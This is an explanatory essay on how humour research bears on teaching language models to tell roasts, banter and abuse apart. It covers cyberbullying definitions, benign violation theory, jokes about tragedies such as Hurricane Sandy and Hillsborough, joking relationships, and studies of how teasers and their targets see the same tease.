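# Can an AI model learn the line between roasting, banter and abuse?

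## What are roasts, banter and abuse, and what would a model have to learn?

Roasting, banter and verbal abuse all use insults, often the same ones. At a roast, performers or friends insult a named person for comedy, and by convention that person has agreed to it. Banter is mutual, playful insulting between people who take it as friendly. Abuse is a broad term for conduct that harms its target, including harassment, which is unwanted conduct that degrades, intimidates or humiliates someone. Language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind chatbots, now write insults on request, and online platforms use models to help decide which insults to remove.

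The sentence "Nobody would notice if you stopped turning up" can be a roast, banter or abuse, depending on the social context, meaning the facts outside the wording: who speaks, to whom and about whom, their history, the occasion and the audience. It is a roast when a comedian says it on stage to a retiring football coach, who is laughing in the front row and will have the microphone last. It is banter when someone types it in a group chat to a friend who always arrives late, and the friend replies with something worse. It is abuse when an office worker sends it to a colleague on Monday, on Wednesday and again on Friday, after the colleague has asked for the messages to stop.

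*Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter, 2020) describes a real Twitter exchange in which one user answers another with a short burst of swearing in capital letters. The message looks like bullying on its own, but in the thread two friends or equals are trading jokes and nobody else has joined in, so the researchers were confident that it was harmless. They used a program to pick out aggressive-sounding tweets, then paid people to read them in context. These readers found aggressive wording in 74.8% of the tweets but intent to harm in only 16.1%.

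The philosopher Gaut (1998), in *Just Joking*, similarly distinguishes a joke's text from a particular telling of it, because the same text can carry different attitudes. Jewish and black comedians, for example, sometimes use the same stereotypes as racists in order to subvert them. An essay in the New Statesman (2018) gives the example of the Irish drinking joke, which one Irish person may tell another in celebration and someone else may tell as a put-down.

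### What the words mean

The roast began in America. A guest of honour sits among friends and admirers who mix insults with real tributes, and the speakers often get some of the same treatment. In the online version, people post a photograph of themselves and invite strangers to mock it, with much less praise.

The Oxford English Dictionary defines banter as "teasing, joking, or humorously mocking remarks exchanged playfully with another person or group" (quoted in *The Lived Experience of Play and How It Relates to Psychological Wellbeing*). The word "exchanged" matters because banter goes both ways. In *Understanding Alternative Bullying Perspectives Through Research Engagement With Young People*, O'Brien (2019) asked what banter was, and a pupil at an English boarding school gave another condition, that "everyone knows it is a joke".

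Teasing is a looser term, and it need not be mutual. A student in *The Lived Experience of Play* had fainted in an operating theatre, and before the next operation the staff told her not to fall over in this one. She found it affectionate. But the target of a tease has to work out that it is a joke, which the teaser already knows. Kruger (2006) argued that the kind intention is therefore likely to be clearer to the teaser than to the target, and that targets might not be much comforted even if they saw it.

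Harassment differs from all of these because the target does not want it. Legal definitions add other conditions and vary from place to place. *Banter within the NHS* describes a British workshop for health workers that used the definition of harassment in section 26 of the Equality Act 2010.

Researchers have tried to define cyberbullying more exactly, but they have not agreed on a definition. The psychologist Dan Olweus described schoolyard bullying by repetition, harmful intent and an imbalance of power. *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text* (2018) quotes a definition that applies the same criteria online: the act is aggressive and intentional, it happens repeatedly and over time, and the victim cannot easily fight back. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that cyberbullying typically targets one individual. Hate speech,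 by contrast, attacks a group for a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, and a single post can qualify.

Other researchers drop some of these conditions. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (2024) cites a definition that still requires intent but allows the victim to be a group. *Automatic Detection of Cyberbullying in Social Media Text* itself defines cyberbullying as content that an individual publishes online and that is aggressive or hurtful against a victim. One argument for loosening the repetition requirement is that a single post can reach its victim many times as others forward it. For Ziems and colleagues, two aggressive messages to a victim count as repetition, even if they come from different people in the same thread.

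These choices determine which messages count as cyberbullying. Three messages in a week to an unwilling colleague meet the strict definition if the colleague cannot easily fight back, for example because the sender is a manager, but one message does not. Under the loosest definition one message may be enough, but then the friend's message in the group chat would count too, since it is also aggressive if one reads only the words. Age also affects the label. *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (Diaz-Garcia and Carvalho, 2025) associates cyberbullying mainly with school and adolescence, so "harassment" is probably the better word for two adults at work.

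The people involved don't find the boundary obvious either. In *I felt angry, but I couldn't do anything about it*, an interview study of Taiwanese high school students, 26 of 48 had trouble telling cyberbullying from "just having fun". A British university student in *A Thematic Analysis of Students' Perceptions and Experiences of Bullying* distinguished a joke among friends from repeated teasing about someone's appearance, which the student thought could be devastating. Several of O'Brien's pupils also considered repetition important, although she cites earlier work in which young people did not.

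Intent is harder still. For *It Can Be a "Very Fine Line"*, Newman, Warburton and Russell (2022) interviewed 18 professional footballers in England, most of them around twenty years old. Some were sure that bullying is deliberate, but others thought a player could bully someone without noticing, which any definition that requires intent would exclude.

People who try to draw the line tend to use four criteria: consent, power, shared context and real tragedy. An insult is easier to defend if its target has agreed to it. Joking about people with less power than the speaker (punching down) looks worse than joking about people with more (punching up). People who know one another and the occasion can take an insult as play when an outsider would take it as an attack. A joke that draws on an actual death, illness or disaster needs more justification than a joke about a haircut.

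### Funny, hurtful, wrong

Whether a joke was funny, whether it hurt somebody, and whether it was wrong are separate questions. Arguments about a joke often stall because one person thinks it was acceptable because it was funny, and another thinks it was wrong because it hurt somebody.

A joke can be funny and hurtful at once. James, the most experienced of the footballers Newman and colleagues interviewed, said that when a dressing room starts calling a player "fatty", the player never shows that it affects him. If he did, the others would do it more, because they consider it funny. A joke can also be unfunny and harmless, as when a feeble joke at a roast gets no laugh and hurts no one.

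Whether something is funny is also a separate question from whether it is wrong. Gaut imagines a man called Joe, who keeps doing funny things by accident and has a fragile ego. Gaut thinks there is nothing wrong with being amused by Joe, but one ought not to laugh at him. The philosopher David Shoemaker gave a harsher example in a talk covered by The Irish Rover's *Speaking of dull and uninteresting* (2026). At the roast of Tom Brady, an American football player who had retired, come back and retired again, the comedian Nikki Glaser sympathised that it is hard to leave something "that's not your pregnant girlfriend". Shoemaker held that the joke is funny precisely because it is mean. If it also hurt the girlfriend, it would hurt a third party who neither took part in the roast nor agreed to it.

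Some philosophers think that whether a joke is funny depends partly on whether it is immoral. On the view Gaut calls ethicism, a bad attitude in the telling counts against the humour, though a clever joke may still be funny. He points out that a "dead baby" joke may be funny when a decent parent tells it but not when a child molester does. The psychologists McGraw and Warren hold that people laugh at what seems wrong and acceptable at the same time. Even if wrongness and humour are connected, it does not follow that an immoral joke cannot be funny.

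In *Taking Humour (Ethics) Seriously, But Not Too Seriously*, Benatar argues that a joke can hurt someone without being wrong. Jokes about a tyrant may wound him badly, but he has no moral complaint, least of all against the people he oppresses. If offence alone made a joke wrong, Benatar says, anyone sufficiently hypersensitive could veto everyone else's humour. He still thinks it wrong to tell crude jokes to prudes if the only result is their mortification. He also thinks a joke can be wrong without hurting anybody, because he treats a defect in the teller as a ground for criticism separate from the joke's effects. A man who tells a racist joke out of real contempt, to friends who already share that contempt, may cause no fresh injury that evening, but he still expresses it.

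The wording of the question therefore matters to anyone building a model. "Is this offensive?" could be asking whether a remark hurts or whether it is wrong, and two careful people may answer differently because they understood the question differently. A crowd's laughter is evidence that a remark is funny, but poor evidence about whether it is hurtful or wrong.

### Judging jokes, writing jokes, and how people teach a model to do either

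A model may have either of two jobs. As a judge, it receives an existing message, sometimes with the surrounding conversation, and returns a score or a verdict such as "harassment" or "not harassment". It can be too strict and punish friends for their banter, or too lax and let the colleague keep getting abusive messages.

When a model is the writer, it is asked to produce the jokes, perhaps for a roast of a friend who is turning forty. It has less evidence than a judge, who may be able to see how the target replied. The writer has to guess how the target will react, and usually has only the requester's word that the target is a friend, that there will be a party, and that jokes about the divorce are acceptable. Refusing every such request would be safe in one sense, but it wouldn't help the many people who have a real party to go to.

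People can give a model a line to follow in three ways: with labelled examples, with preferences between answers, and with written instructions.

Labelled examples are the oldest of these. Researchers or companies recruit people, called annotators, to read each item and label it. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible, and its makers test it on items not used in training. Ziems and colleagues, for example, hired 170 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to get six of seven questions right on a quiz, and then earned 12 cents per thread. They saw the whole thread and up to 15 recent messages from the author to the other people in it. They spent about a minute or less on half of the threads.

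The workers answered separate questions about aggressive language, repetition, harmful intent, visibility to other users and the balance of power. Three of them read each thread, and the researchers kept the answer that at least two had chosen, which is called a majority label. Annotators often disagree, and a majority label doesn't show this. The workers also judged intuitively whether each tweet was cyberbullying. That judgment had a correlation of 0.68 with harmful intent and 0.22 with aggressive language (1 would be a perfect match).

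However, when the researchers trained basic statistical classifiers on features of the text alone, the classifiers caught 84.8% of the tweets with aggressive language but 44.4% of those with harmful intent. That share, called recall, rose to 67.7% for harmful intent when the features mostly described the relationship and the thread, such as who followed whom and how often the target wrote back. But about two in three of the tweets flagged as harmful in intent did not have that label. These classifiers are far simpler than current language models, but any model given only the words lacks the same information about the relationship and the thread.

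The labels can also be wrong when the target laughs along. Under the instructions for harmful intent, the target "does not respond agreeably as to a joke". But Kevin, another of the footballers in the study by Newman and colleagues, said that players sometimes laugh along to cover their insecurity, and that teammates then take it further. An annotator who followed the instructions could label such a thread harmless, and a model that learned to reproduce that label would make the same error.

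Preference training requires less of the annotator. The model writes two answers to the same request, say one roast about the friend's cooking and one about his divorce, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. In a common version, if the two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Further training pushes the original model towards answers that score well. This suits the writing job, because people can often say which of two jokes is better without being able to explain why. But the person choosing is rarely the target of the joke. They may pick the divorce joke just because it is funnier, and the data won't include how the friend feels about it.

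Developers can describe the line in written instructions, which they can place in front of every conversation or use during training by having a model grade answers against them. Written instructions are easy to read, argue over and change, and developers can combine them with the other two methods. But the model still has to work out whether a rule applies. "Do not help to insult someone who has asked for it to stop" covers the office worker's messages if the model knows about the request, but it doesn't help a latecomer who has had enough of the group chat and has never said so.

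## When can something wrong, or a real tragedy, be funny?

People laugh at things they think are wrong, and sometimes at jokes about events that killed people. Benign violation theory is an attempt to explain when they do. It grew out of *A theory of humor* by Veatch (1998), which described humour as a state in which someone sees a situation as normal while something in it violates their own emotional commitment to how things ought to be. McGraw and Warren turned this idea into a testable hypothesis.

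*Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010) holds that something is funny when, and only when, three conditions are all met. A person must see the situation as a violation, meaning that it threatens their sense of how the world ought to be. They must also see it as benign, or okay, and they must see it both ways at the same time. Tickling is a simple example because it is a mock attack. A child laughs when a parent does it but not when a stranger does, because the stranger might be a real threat. People can't tickle themselves because then there is no attack.

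A violation can seem benign in three ways. One norm may forbid something while another allows it. For example, ordinary manners forbid insulting a guest of honour, but the conventions of a roast allow it. Someone may care little about the norm, as an atheist may care little about blasphemy. Or the violation may be psychologically distant, meaning it feels far away in time or space, socially distant, or unreal.

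Two older families of theory are less able to explain when tragedy is funny. Superiority theories trace laughter to a feeling of triumph over someone else, and incongruity theories trace it to a mismatch between what people expect and what they get. McGraw and Warren point out that killing a loved one by accident would be incongruous and assert superiority, but is unlikely to be funny. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Warren, Barsky and McGraw add that both apes and humans laugh more when chased or tickled than when chasing or tickling others. A joke also doesn't have to be surprising. The cartoon South Park killed the same character in 78 of its first 79 episodes, and viewers kept laughing. In *Differentiating What Is Humorous From What Is Not*, Warren and McGraw (2016) found that researchers used "incongruity" in at least four senses (surprise, juxtaposition,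 atypicality and violation), and argued that none of these is enough to separate funny experiences from unfunny ones.

### The first experiments

McGraw and Warren ran five small studies for the 2010 paper. In the first, 66 people on a university campus read four short stories, each in two versions. In one story, a dying father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with the father's remains. The son buries the ashes in the control version and snorts them in the violation version. Averaged over the four stories, 44% of readers said the violation version had made them laugh, compared with 5% for the control version.

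The funniest story was about a company that hired a rabbi to promote its pork products. It made 62% of readers laugh, but only 21% thought the behaviour was wrong. When the mother of a bride pocketed the bar staff's tips, 94% thought it was wrong and 32% laughed. Supporters of the theory can reply that hiring the rabbi violates a social expectation rather than a moral rule. That is probably right, but then the researchers asked about only some of what they count as a violation, because their question was whether the behaviour was "wrong (i.e., immoral)".

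The second study tested whether people have to make both appraisals at once to be amused. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis watched 73 people read about Keith and noted who smiled or laughed. Of those who could see his behaviour as both wrong and not wrong, 44% did, compared with 13% of those who saw it only one way.

For the third study, 36 students read about a man who uses his kitten for sexual pleasure. In the harmless version the kitten purrs, and in the harmful version it whines. The harmless version amused 61% of its readers (11 people) and the harmful version 28% (5 people). In both groups, 72% thought the behaviour was wrong and 94% were disgusted, so most of the students who were amused were also disgusted.

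The fourth study compared people who cared more and less about the norm. Eighty students read about a church or a credit union that raffles off a Hummer, a large off-road vehicle, to attract members. The church's raffle amused 92% of the students who never went to church and 62% of those who did. This fits the theory, but judging by the percentages, only 13 non-churchgoers read that version. The credit union's raffle also amused 56% of its readers, although it was supposed to contain no violation. McGraw and Warren suspect those readers were thinking of the sexual meaning of "hummer".

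### Distance, severity and time

The last of the five studies was about distance. Students plotted two points on a graph, about 16 or about 4 centimetres apart, because an earlier experiment by other psychologists had suggested that plotting distant points makes people feel more distant in general. Forty of them then read about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The story amused 73% of those who had plotted distant points and 39% of those who had plotted close ones. This result is hard to rely on because Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, repeated the plotting exercise and failed to find the effects on social and food judgments that the earlier experiment had reported. They did not test humour, but if plotting points does not make people feel distant, feeling distant cannot explain why the two groups differed.

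In *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?*, McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012) predicted that distance would make severe violations, which they call tragedies, funnier and mild ones, which they call mishaps, less funny. They reasoned that humour needs some threat but not too much. Distance should reduce the excessive threat of a tragedy, but a mishap has little threat to lose.

To test how time affects humor, researchers asked 87 students which of two events they would be more likely to find humorous. When the choice was between being hit by a car five years ago and being hit by one yesterday, 99% chose the older event, but only 18% did so when the event was stubbing a toe. In another study, 70 people each recalled an incident that had become either more or less funny to them. The incidents that had become funnier were more severe, at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5 for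 those that had become less funny.

Three more studies tested the other kinds of distance. In one, people read about a woman who found out she had been donating real money by text message, and imagined her as either a friend or a stranger. The other two used photographs of a man with a finger sticking out of his eye socket and a man with a frozen beard. People rated how funny each was from 0 to 5.

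| Kind of distance | People | Severe event, close | Severe event, distant | Mild event, close | Mild event, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social: friend or stranger loses $1,880 or $50 | 90 | 2.18 | 2.65 | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Reality: photograph described as real or fake | 67 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Space: photograph made to look near or far | 350 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 1.33 |

The averages move in the predicted direction every time. But for the finger photograph, the closest example here to a horrifying event, the effect of distance was not statistically significant in either study (p = .14 and p = .06). The scores are also low. Even with distance, the photograph was rated only 0.90 out of 5. The students who picked the older car accident as funnier were only comparing two accidents, and they may not have found either one funny. McGraw himself told Nautilus magazine, "Most of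 the time we don't think tragedies are funny."

Unlike these events, Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in October 2012, was a disaster that killed real people. For *The Rise and Fall of Humor*, McGraw, Williams and Warren (2013) recruited more than a thousand people online on ten dates, from the day before the storm made landfall to the following February, and asked them to rate three tweets supposedly written by the hurricane. Jarrett (2014), in *Locating the "sweet spot" when jokes about tragedy are seen as funny*, quotes one in which the storm has "just destroyed a Starbucks. Now I'm a pumpkin spice hurricane."

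During the first week, people found the tweets funniest before the storm arrived and less funny as the damage became clear. From two weeks after the storm, they found the tweets funnier each week until the ratings peaked on day 36. The ratings then declined up to the last survey on day 99. Jarrett reports that offensiveness ratings fell as time passed after the storm.

The tweets were less funny at two weeks and at 99 days than at the peak. According to the theory, the storm was still too threatening at two weeks and no longer threatening enough by day 99. The offensiveness ratings matter because humour ratings alone cannot show whether a joke upset people or had gone stale. The later decline might also have happened simply because people had stopped thinking about Sandy and the jokes were no longer topical.

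The study measured how strangers' reactions to fairly gentle jokes changed over about three months. The tweets are written in the storm's voice, and the one Jarrett quotes makes fun of a coffee chain and a seasonal drink. They do not mock anyone who had drowned or lost a home. The researchers recruited raters from the general online public, so most had not lost anyone. The study therefore does not establish that people may joke about a disaster after 36 days, and it cannot show when, or whether, a bereaved family would find a joke about their own loss funny.

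### Does the theory hold up?

The basic finding has survived at least two attempts to repeat it. In *What makes things funny?*, a student project at the University of Cape Town, Westwood criticised McGraw and Warren for asking about laughter, since people often laugh for social reasons, and for using a statistical method unsuited to yes-or-no answers. Westwood instead asked 204 students whether the stories were amusing, and scored the answers in three ways. The students found the versions with violations more amusing under all three scoring methods.

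In *Are Benign Violations Necessary for Humor?*, Earleywine and Mankoff gave 487 students four of the original stories and four new jokes. For all four stories, students who saw the behaviour as both wrong and not wrong found it funnier than the other students did. But the results for one of the new jokes, about an atom that has lost an electron and is "positive" about it, count against the theory's claim that a violation is necessary. The 461 students who said there was nothing wrong with the joke at all rated it 1.51 for funniness on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.64 for the original stories. Earleywine and Mankoff concluded that a benign violation is sufficient for humour but not necessary. Even "sufficient" seems too strong, because the students who saw Keith's behaviour as both wrong and not wrong rated his story only 0.95.

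McGraw and Warren explain cases like the atom by saying that a pun breaks one rule of language while obeying another. A HuffPost article objects that people bend the meanings of words all the time, so everyday speech would be constantly hilarious if this were enough. The objection is a good one because, if every bent word counts as a violation, the theory can explain any joke after the fact but can't predict which bent words will be funny. According to a review of his book *Joking Asides* (2016), the folklorist Elliott Oring has a related complaint, that the theory neglects appropriate incongruity, which roughly means that two things that don't belong together turn out to fit.

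*Play-mirth theory* (Hatzithomas, 2024) offers a rival account, in which a joke works when something serious suddenly seems less serious and this change suits what the listener wants. Hatzithomas asked 104 Greek students to recall one joke that had worked and one that had failed. By his measure, both of his conditions were present in 96.2% of the successful jokes and 1.0% of the failed ones, compared with 43.3% and 4.8% for a benign violation. The gap is weaker evidence for his account than it looks, because asking whether a joke suited what someone wanted comes close to asking whether they liked it. The 43.3% figure also depends on whether students think of a successful joke as "wrong", a word that few people would use for a pun.

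A newer dispute concerns construal level theory, which holds that psychologically distant things make people think more abstractly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at a 2025 conference, repeated 20 published studies with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 failed to replicate. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* had already defended the theory against an earlier failed replication, citing recent large, preregistered studies that did find the effect.

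The audit casts doubt mainly on the role that some versions of benign violation theory give to abstraction. McGraw and colleagues argued in 2012 that distance makes tragedies funnier by reducing threat, and that abstract thinking has trouble explaining why closeness makes a stubbed toe funnier. *You Must Be Joking!* (Kant and Norman, 2019) is one of the later accounts that do rely on abstraction. It connects the theory to construal level theory and suggests that people see distant violations more abstractly.

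Benign violation theory is therefore incomplete as a general theory of humour, but it does better at explaining why people can be amused by something they disapprove of. Most of the evidence for that explanation comes from students reading short, odd stories, and it may not hold in other cultures. Westwood describes an unpublished study in which Indian participants found the original stories funnier than Americans did but did not recognise the violations in them.

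### Amusement is not permission

The theory would fail as a test of which jokes about tragedy are acceptable, because "benign" describes how the event seems to the person laughing. Warren, Barsky and McGraw say that a violation can seem benign because the observer does not care about the victim, such as a villain who steps on a rake. A bully could enjoy a victim's humiliation for the same reason. Hatzithomas similarly writes that a joke that is bad for others and good for us may still be humorous. In the kitten study, changing the animal's reaction more than doubled the number of amused readers without changing how many thought the man's behaviour was wrong.

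People also differ in how readily they see a joke as benign. *Does a stronger moral identity lead to a more reserved sense of humor?* discusses "cavalier humor beliefs", the attitude that a joke is only a joke and shouldn't be examined critically. People with this attitude enjoy morally offensive jokes more, so a joke about a recent shooting could make them laugh but silence other people.

*When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas* describes an earlier finding that mirth made people more permissive about breaking moral rules in hypothetical dilemmas. Elevation, the good feeling of watching someone behave admirably, had the opposite effect, so a good mood does not explain the result. If mirth affects annotators the same way when they read jokes, they might give a very funny joke about a tragedy a milder label than a clumsy one that does the same harm.

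A death feels closer to a relative than to a stranger, which affects whether they can find a joke about it funny. *Smiling at moral misbehaviors* (Franchin, 2023) gives a small-scale example: someone slips in the snow, and the friend walking beside them laughs, but the person who fell finds it less funny. The difference is far greater with a fatal accident, and the event fades faster for some people than for others. A year after a plane crash, a victim's widow still remembers which airline it was, while most people have to be reminded.

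But people close to a tragedy may still welcome humour. Medical Xpress (2022) covered interviews with ten middle-aged or older Canadians who had each lost a close family member in the previous two years. Seven said that humour could trigger their grief, particularly if the dead person had enjoyed it, and eight said that it had helped them recover, so at least five said both. They were talking about humour in general rather than jokes about the death, but their answers suggest that bereaved people have no single reaction that a model could learn.

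People who face danger often joke about it. *Sanity through Insanity*, a study of dark humour among American veterans, cites a description of such humour as arising from a dangerous situation and reflecting the group that made it. When a soldier jokes about an explosion with others who survived it, distance cannot explain why they find the joke acceptable, because they all lived through the event. A group norm that allows such jokes is a better explanation, and that norm does not apply to an outsider who repeats the joke to a survivor's family.

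Distance can also shrink. An anniversary, a trial, a film or a similar accident can bring an event close again, at least for the people it affected. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. New inquests opened 25 years later and sat for two years, and families heard in detail how their relatives had died. Someone who used only the date of the disaster to judge whether a joke was "too soon" would have counted those two years among the safest times to tell it.

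### What a model would need to know

Developers of joke-writing systems use benign violation theory. In *HUMORCHAIN* (2025), a system that generates humour about images, benignity means "contextual cues mitigating the perceived harm". *HumorGen* (2026) has a language model write jokes as several characters, one of which, the Optimist, is based on the theory. Its developers say, however, that such theories provide no recipe for constructing jokes. Both systems treat benignity partly as something a writer can build into the joke. A silly voice or an obvious exaggeration may well help, but McGraw and Warren hold that whether a violation is benign depends on the person who hears it. The same silly voice could make the joke more hurtful to someone whose brother was on the ferry.

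A model first needs some measure of severity, because a single yes-or-no input for "real tragedy" would be too crude. Severity changes how the passing of time affects a joke. A joke about a colleague's spilled coffee is best on the same day, but it makes sense to wait before joking about the colleague's car accident. The number of deaths is an obvious measure of severity for public disasters but a poor one for private life, where a single miscarriage may be the worst thing that has ever happened to the person reading the joke.

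A computer can easily calculate how much time has passed since an event, but the model first has to identify which event the joke is about. A model that finished training in the spring will have no information about a ferry that sank in the summer unless someone supplies it or the model looks it up. The model should also check for anniversaries and trials. The Sandy ratings tracked how funny people found the jokes rather than how acceptable, which is a reason not to assume that jokes become steadily more acceptable over time.

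Suppose the model does know about the ferry, and a user asks for jokes about it. One joke is in the voice of the company's safety officer, who has never seen a lifeboat. Another is about how the drowning passengers looked. The first mocks people who may have been responsible, and the second mocks the dead. A keyword filter for the ferry's name would block both jokes, and a rule based on how much time has passed would eventually allow both. A model has to work out who the joke mocks, which is often harder than recognising the disaster.

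A model also has to consider who will hear the joke. A joke among a rescue crew may help them get through the week, but the same joke posted on a memorial page reaches the families. When a comedian joked about George Floyd at the roast of Kevin Hart, people outside the room could also hear about it. A model writing for a private party can ask who will be there. If the user plans to post the joke publicly, the model should assume that someone close to what happened may read it.

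Some jokes about tragedies depend on a false claim about what happened. After Hillsborough, police officers and newspapers blamed drunken supporters for the crush, but in 2016 the inquest jury found that the supporters' behaviour had not contributed to it. A joke that relies on the old accusation repeats it against the dead. This is a particular danger with football disasters, which xAI's chatbot Grok has written posts about. A model therefore needs to check facts as well as judge taste, even decades later, because the accusation is still false.

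## How do friendship and setting change what an insult means?

A violation can seem benign because one norm allows what another forbids, and some norms apply only to particular pairs of people. In 1940 the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown described joking relationships, in which custom permits, and sometimes requires, one person to tease another, who must not take offence. One of his examples was the relationship between a man and his mother's brother.

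Radcliffe-Brown thought joking relationships arise where the social structure both joins two people and keeps them apart. A marriage, for example, makes allies of two families whose interests may still clash. In-laws could easily quarrel, and he thought custom prevents this by having them either treat each other with exaggerated respect or insult each other freely. The reference entry *joking relationships* adds that he separated symmetrical relationships, where both people may tease, from asymmetrical ones, where only one may. In a transcript, an asymmetrical relationship would look like bullying because all the insults go one way.

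In *Joking relations*, Mauss brought together joking customs from North America, Melanesia, Australia and Africa. Most were between relatives by blood or marriage, and they allowed teasing, insults and even bullying in societies where people otherwise had to speak respectfully. But a rule against taking offence can only stop people from showing it, so an uncle who doesn't object to his nephew's insults may be used to them or may dread every visit.

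Joking can also come before a friendship. Among the Manding peoples of West Africa, members of certain clans are joking partners by birth, but any two willing people can become joking partners once they are at ease with each other. In *Joking, joke telling and the making of mutuality*, Niehaus draws on long fieldwork in Bushbuckridge, South Africa, and interprets joking there as a way to seek close relationships as life has become more precarious. A new colleague who opens with an insult may be offering friendship, but the other person may not want it.

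Most friends and colleagues have no such custom. They work out what they may say to each other, usually without discussing it, and they can disagree about what they have settled on.

### Mock impoliteness

Linguists call friendly rudeness mock impoliteness. Geoffrey Leech proposed a "Banter Principle", which Trudgill's *Where did banter come from* explains as pretending to be rude to somebody to reinforce solidarity. In Leech's version, the speaker says something obviously untrue and impolite. The listener sees that the speaker can't be serious and concludes that the two are close enough to do without politeness.

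*Jocular mockery in computer-mediated communication* (Maíz-Arévalo, 2015) quotes Jonathan Culpeper's definition of banter as a remark that is impolite on the surface but that people understand is not meant to offend. Michael Haugh and Derek Bousfield, who studied banter among men in Australia and north-west Britain, focused more on how the people present judge a remark. Their abstract, quoted in Improbable Research's *Jocular mockery (and mock impoliteness)* (2016), connects the judgment that a remark is "non-impolite" to a shared ethos of not taking oneself too seriously. Among people who don't share that ethos, the same remark may be rude.

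Haugh and Bousfield analyse mockery by asking what triggered it, how the speaker framed it as a joke, and how the target responded. Suppose Priya posts a photo of a loaf in a group chat of old flatmates, captioned "Six months of practice." Dan writes, "AMAZING!!! does it come with a chisel". Priya answers that it comes with a free dentist, and that at least she has never set fire to a birthday cake. Sam, who joined the chat last week, adds, "Yeah, that looks pretty bad," and nobody replies.

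Priya's caption prompts the tease because it is a mild boast. In Maíz-Arévalo's Facebook exchanges, too, friends often responded to apparent bragging with mockery. Dan shows he is joking by contrasting loud praise with a chisel, which nobody believes the bread needs. His message is only an invitation to banter until Priya replies. She accepts it by adding the dentist, and then she mocks Dan's cake. Her reply turns his tease into banter because both are now playing.

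Sam's words are milder than Dan's but more likely to hurt. They contain no exaggeration and could be literally true, and Sam has no history with Priya to suggest they were meant as a joke. A filter that scored only the wording might well rate the remarks about the chisel and the dentist as worse. The silence afterwards is hard to interpret, because Priya may be upset or everyone may have gone to bed.

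### The signals of teasing

The psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues described a tease in 2001 as an intentional provocation about something that matters to the target, accompanied by playful signals that the speaker does not mean it literally. A tease needs both parts, because the provocation would be an insult without the signals, which on their own would just be fooling around. Teasers usually give these signals indirectly, with a wink or a smile, instead of announcing a joke.

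In person, people signal play by exaggerating, changing their tone of voice, smiling, laughing just before or after the remark, and pausing at the right moment. Exaggeration, stock phrases and sudden changes of subject carry over to text almost unchanged. When a participant in Maíz-Arévalo's study posted a photograph of himself in a hammock in Doha, a friend commented that the grass verges needed a trim. He replied, "Bring your verge-trimmers!"

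Writers have to replace the other signals, using capitals, repeated letters and exclamation marks for tone, and emoticons or typed laughter for a smile. Timing is only partly preserved, because a four-minute gap could be a comic delay, hesitation or an unrelated interruption. Maíz-Arévalo, citing earlier work on chat rooms, notes that people don't show anything by accident in text. A typed "haha" is deliberate, so it doesn't show whether the target's face fell first.

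Old friends may also leave out signals that they are joking, such as emoji and exclamation marks, because they know each other well enough to recognize a joke without them. A model that looked only for those signals would mistake banter between some of the closest friends for hostility. It would also be easy to fool, since anyone can put a winking face after a cruel remark.

### What teasers mean and what targets see

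Kruger, Gordon and Kuban (2006), in *Intentions in Teasing*, tested whether targets recognise the teaser's good intentions. They began with 35 pairs of college roommates. One roommate in each pair recalled a time they had teased the other, and both then privately rated the teasing from 1 to 11 for how humorous, mean, light-hearted, hurtful and annoying it was. On the combined score, where a higher number is more positive, the teasers averaged 7.77 and the targets 6.82.

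To test whether teasers rate teasing more positively because they choose flattering examples, the researchers asked 35 couples to rate four teases each, two that the teaser had recalled and two that the target had recalled. Teasers again gave the more positive ratings, whoever had recalled the tease. No teaser rated their own intentions below the midpoint of the scale. Targets saw those intentions as less kind and thought it mattered less that their partner was "just kidding".

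The gap was wider when 87 students thought about friends and family. Those who recalled teasing someone averaged 8.49, and those who recalled being teased averaged 6.53. For teases about appearance, the averages were 8.78 and 5.59, but for teases about behaviour, such as a sister's spelling, they were only 7.90 and 7.21. These comparisons are rough because some groups were tiny (only five teasers described a tease about behaviour) and the teasers and targets recalled different events.

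Kruger and colleagues tested whether teasers could close the gap by explaining themselves. They asked 315 students to describe a time they had teased someone, and half also wrote down what they had intended. Another 315 students each read one description. Without the explanation, teasers averaged 7.61 and readers 6.61. With it, the averages were 7.52 and 6.79, so the explanation removed only about a quarter of the gap, and the reduction was of borderline statistical significance (p = .053).

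The last experiment controlled the teasers' intentions. Students met in groups of three and answered questions such as what their most embarrassing moment was. One of them then wrote a teasing description of another. The experimenter told some teasers to give the person a playful ribbing and others to bring the person down a peg. All three students then rated the description, and 52 groups produced usable results.

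Targets of the unkind teases rated the teasers' intentions as kinder than the teasers themselves did (2.10 versus 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 5). Targets can therefore miss malice as well as kindness. In the playful groups, the teasers' ratings were slightly more positive than the targets', but the difference was not significant. The researchers suspect that some teasers felt uncomfortable mocking someone they had just met.

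They also asked people to rate, from 0 to 10, how much the possibility that the writer was just kidding excused the negative remarks. Teasers who had set out to humble their targets gave an average rating of 5.85, while the targets gave 3.10. So even teasers whom the experimenter had told to be unkind thought joking excused their remarks more than their targets did.

These gaps are mostly moderate. In the studies of roommates, couples, friends and family, the targets' average ratings were still on the positive side of the scale, so most of these teases probably did little damage. None of the participants was older than 36.

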